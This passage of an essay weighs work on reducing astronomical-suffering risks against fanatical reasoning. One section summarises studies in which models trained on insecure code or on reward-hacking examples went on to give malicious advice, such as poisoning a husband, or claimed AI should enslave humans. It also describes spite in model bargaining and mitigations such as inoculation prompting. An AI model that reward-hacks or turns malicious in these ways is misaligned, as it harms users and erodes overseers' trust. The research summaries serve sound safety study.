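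Punishing unfairness can deter it, and is different from spite. But total punishment for a two-point advantage is disproportionate, and responses like that could make a conflict between powerful systems much worse. Two of the newer models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, paid more attention to cost than the others, so the tendency may weaken as models improve.

### How models become malicious

Several experiments on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list show that models can also become malicious without being rewarded for malice. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, some of these models gave malicious advice or claimed that AI should enslave humans. Up to half of their answers were misaligned. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. This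 suggests that the models had learned something about what sort of character would write such code, rather than just how to write it.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by training GPT-4.1 on over a thousand harmless examples of cheating on small tasks such as writing poems. The model went on to encourage users to poison their husbands. But *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes two models that learned to cheat through rewards on coding tasks and did not become egregiously misaligned. Their cheating spread only partially to other tasks.

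Inoculation prompting can reduce the damage. Researchers instruct the model to show the unwanted trait during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) illustrated this with training examples in which every answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model used capitals but answered in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its language. The technique also reduced the malicious behaviour that can spread to other tasks after narrow training.

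However, prompts that resemble the training instruction can bring the trait back. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) added the instruction to only some examples and also trained the model on safe examples with varied, ordinary prompts. The trait then reappeared no more often than in a model trained on clean data. They needed to be confident about the safety of only 5 per cent of the examples, though they repeated these until they made up a quarter of the training.

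None of these models could cause astronomical suffering, and a chatbot that recommends poison may have little in common with a future system that could. Still, the experiments support the second premise better than theory alone does, since researchers can produce, measure and reduce malice. They also support the fourth premise, because a malicious AI could cause extinction as well as suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* argues that preventing malicious characters probably reduces both risks, and the group's *Summer Update 2026* reports that it has decided to concentrate its experiments on malevolent characters.

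### The worst futures may be the hardest to change

Tobias Baumann argues in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* that our ability to influence a future matters as much as the amount of suffering it contains. Suppose the worst futures hold 100 units of expected suffering and milder ones hold 10. A project that could cut the first by 0.01 per cent or the second by 1 per cent would prevent ten times as much suffering by working on the milder futures.

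One reply is that a future can be hard to improve once it arrives but fairly easy to avoid. A permanent dictatorship might be impossible to reform from within, but people can make it less likely beforehand. Macé and colleagues focus on spite for this reason. An AI will usually try to preserve its preferences, so a change made early in training might last. But the researchers aren't confident that developers can shape the preferences of an AI that ends up misaligned, which is the case where this work would matter most.

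### Projects that might backfire

A project can also make things worse. If other AI systems think an AI is less spiteful, they may offer it worse deals because they expect it to give in. Macé and colleagues think this effect is probably small, and judge that reducing spite is only "moderately more likely" to help than to harm. If a project has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 1 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount, the expected reduction is only 0.2 per cent. Each of the fifty people's share then falls from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 25 million.

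Sometimes we can't even say whether an action is more likely to help than to harm. In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) propose setting aside effects on those for whom we have no idea which option is better, and deciding based on the effects on everyone else. They think this favours helping people and animals now over trying to shape the far future. Their method can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, although they argue that this needn't leave people who follow it open to exploitation.

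This is a serious problem for the second premise, though it affects some measures more than others. Because surrogate goals leave each side's demands unchanged, they have fewer ways to backfire than making an AI more yielding. Research can also help determine whether a measure would help or harm before anyone adopts it. The Center on Long-Term Risk spent part of 2025 on methods for judging whether its own projects would reduce s-risks or increase them.

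### Inflated estimates

The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that calculations about existential risk often exaggerate the value of reducing it. One mistake is to confuse the risk in this century with the risk over the whole future. If the 1-in-1,000 risk is spread evenly over ten centuries and the fifty people affect only this century, a 1 per cent cut in this century's share lowers the total by 0.1 per cent.

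The cost is also questionable. Kosonen conservatively assumed that lowering a 1-in-1,000 risk of AI catastrophe by 1 per cent would cost $1 billion. Fifty people at $100,000 a year each would cost $50 million over ten years, so the illustrative estimate assumes that they achieve 20 times as much per dollar as Kosonen assumed.

Applying all these corrections at once (a factor of 5 for possible backfire, 10 for the later centuries and 20 for the cost) would make each person's share a thousand times smaller, at 1 in 5 billion. Someone who puts no limit on disvalue would still count this as 20 billion years of suffering prevented. With the limit used in the table, it counts for 200 years, as much as 200 miserable hens endure in a year. A person who accepts that limit might well do more good by campaigning against cages. Even so, the corrections weaken the argument without making it fanatical,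 because a factor of a thousand is tiny compared with the trillionfold gap between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10^15.

80,000 Hours only sometimes recommends this work, because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities here than in its top priority problems. It also advises people to understand the area well before pursuing substantive goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that a staff shortage is holding back its bargaining research, so a suitable person could probably find something useful to do. But a small field can absorb only a few people, and the shortage doesn't show that the research will succeed.

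### When broad work does more

Broad work tries to reduce many kinds of suffering at once. 80,000 Hours gives the example of international cooperation, which weakens the incentives for war, hostage-taking and torture. Greater moral concern for animals and digital minds could similarly lead to laws that prevent cruelty whatever form it takes.

Suppose the most worrying source of future suffering accounts for a tenth of the expected total. A narrow project that reduces this source by 1 per cent lowers the total by 0.1 per cent. A broad project that reduces every source by 0.2 per cent lowers the total by twice as much, although it reduces the most worrying source by only a fifth as much. If the broad project reduces every source by only 0.05 per cent, the narrow project lowers the total more.

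The comparison also depends on whether we have identified the right source. The Center for Reducing Suffering likens a narrow focus to picking one ticket out of a hundred and hoping it is the longest. People tend to fix on the explanation they find most plausible and neglect the others, so they probably choose narrow projects too readily. Even a fat tail can contain many different dangers, so tail dominance alone does not justify working on just one.

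Narrow work is better when a specific opportunity will soon disappear. DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments, so a reform of international institutions that took fifty years could come too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk looks for a middle course between narrow and broad work. It doesn't consider any single path to catastrophe especially likely, so it studies the character of AI systems, which could matter on many paths.

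### Signs that an argument has turned fanatical

A useful test is to divide the probability by a million and see whether the conclusion changes. Wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive saves about ten minutes of life on average. If crashes were a million times rarer, the belt would save less than a thousandth of a second and wouldn't be worth fastening.

The test lowers the risk in the illustrative estimate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a billion. With the limit on disvalue, each person's work then counts for about ten weeks of suffering, so most people would choose a different career, whereas without a limit it still counts for 20 million years. Someone who would stay in the career even at the lower probability can't defend that choice by saying that 1 in 1,000 is high enough to take seriously, because the choice doesn't depend on it.

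That person isn't necessarily a fanatic, since they may stop at some lower probability. A second cut lowers the risk to 1 in 10^15 and each person's contribution to 20 years. If they stop there, probability does matter to them. If they reply that the suffering might last 10^32 years instead, they are arguing like Pascal's mugger.

Other warning signs are easier to spot in conversation:

- Nobody can name a finding that would lower the estimate. Research on AI bargaining could show that threats are rarer than people feared, but no experiment bears on a stranger's magic powers.
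- The argument works equally well for the opposite action, as with an imaginary AI that punishes people for helping its rival.
- One vivid scenario takes all the resources, although its advocates can't explain why it is likelier than a dozen others.
- The argument demands a serious and certain harm, such as torturing a child, in return for a remote chance of preventing something worse. Testing a language model for spite demands nothing of the kind.
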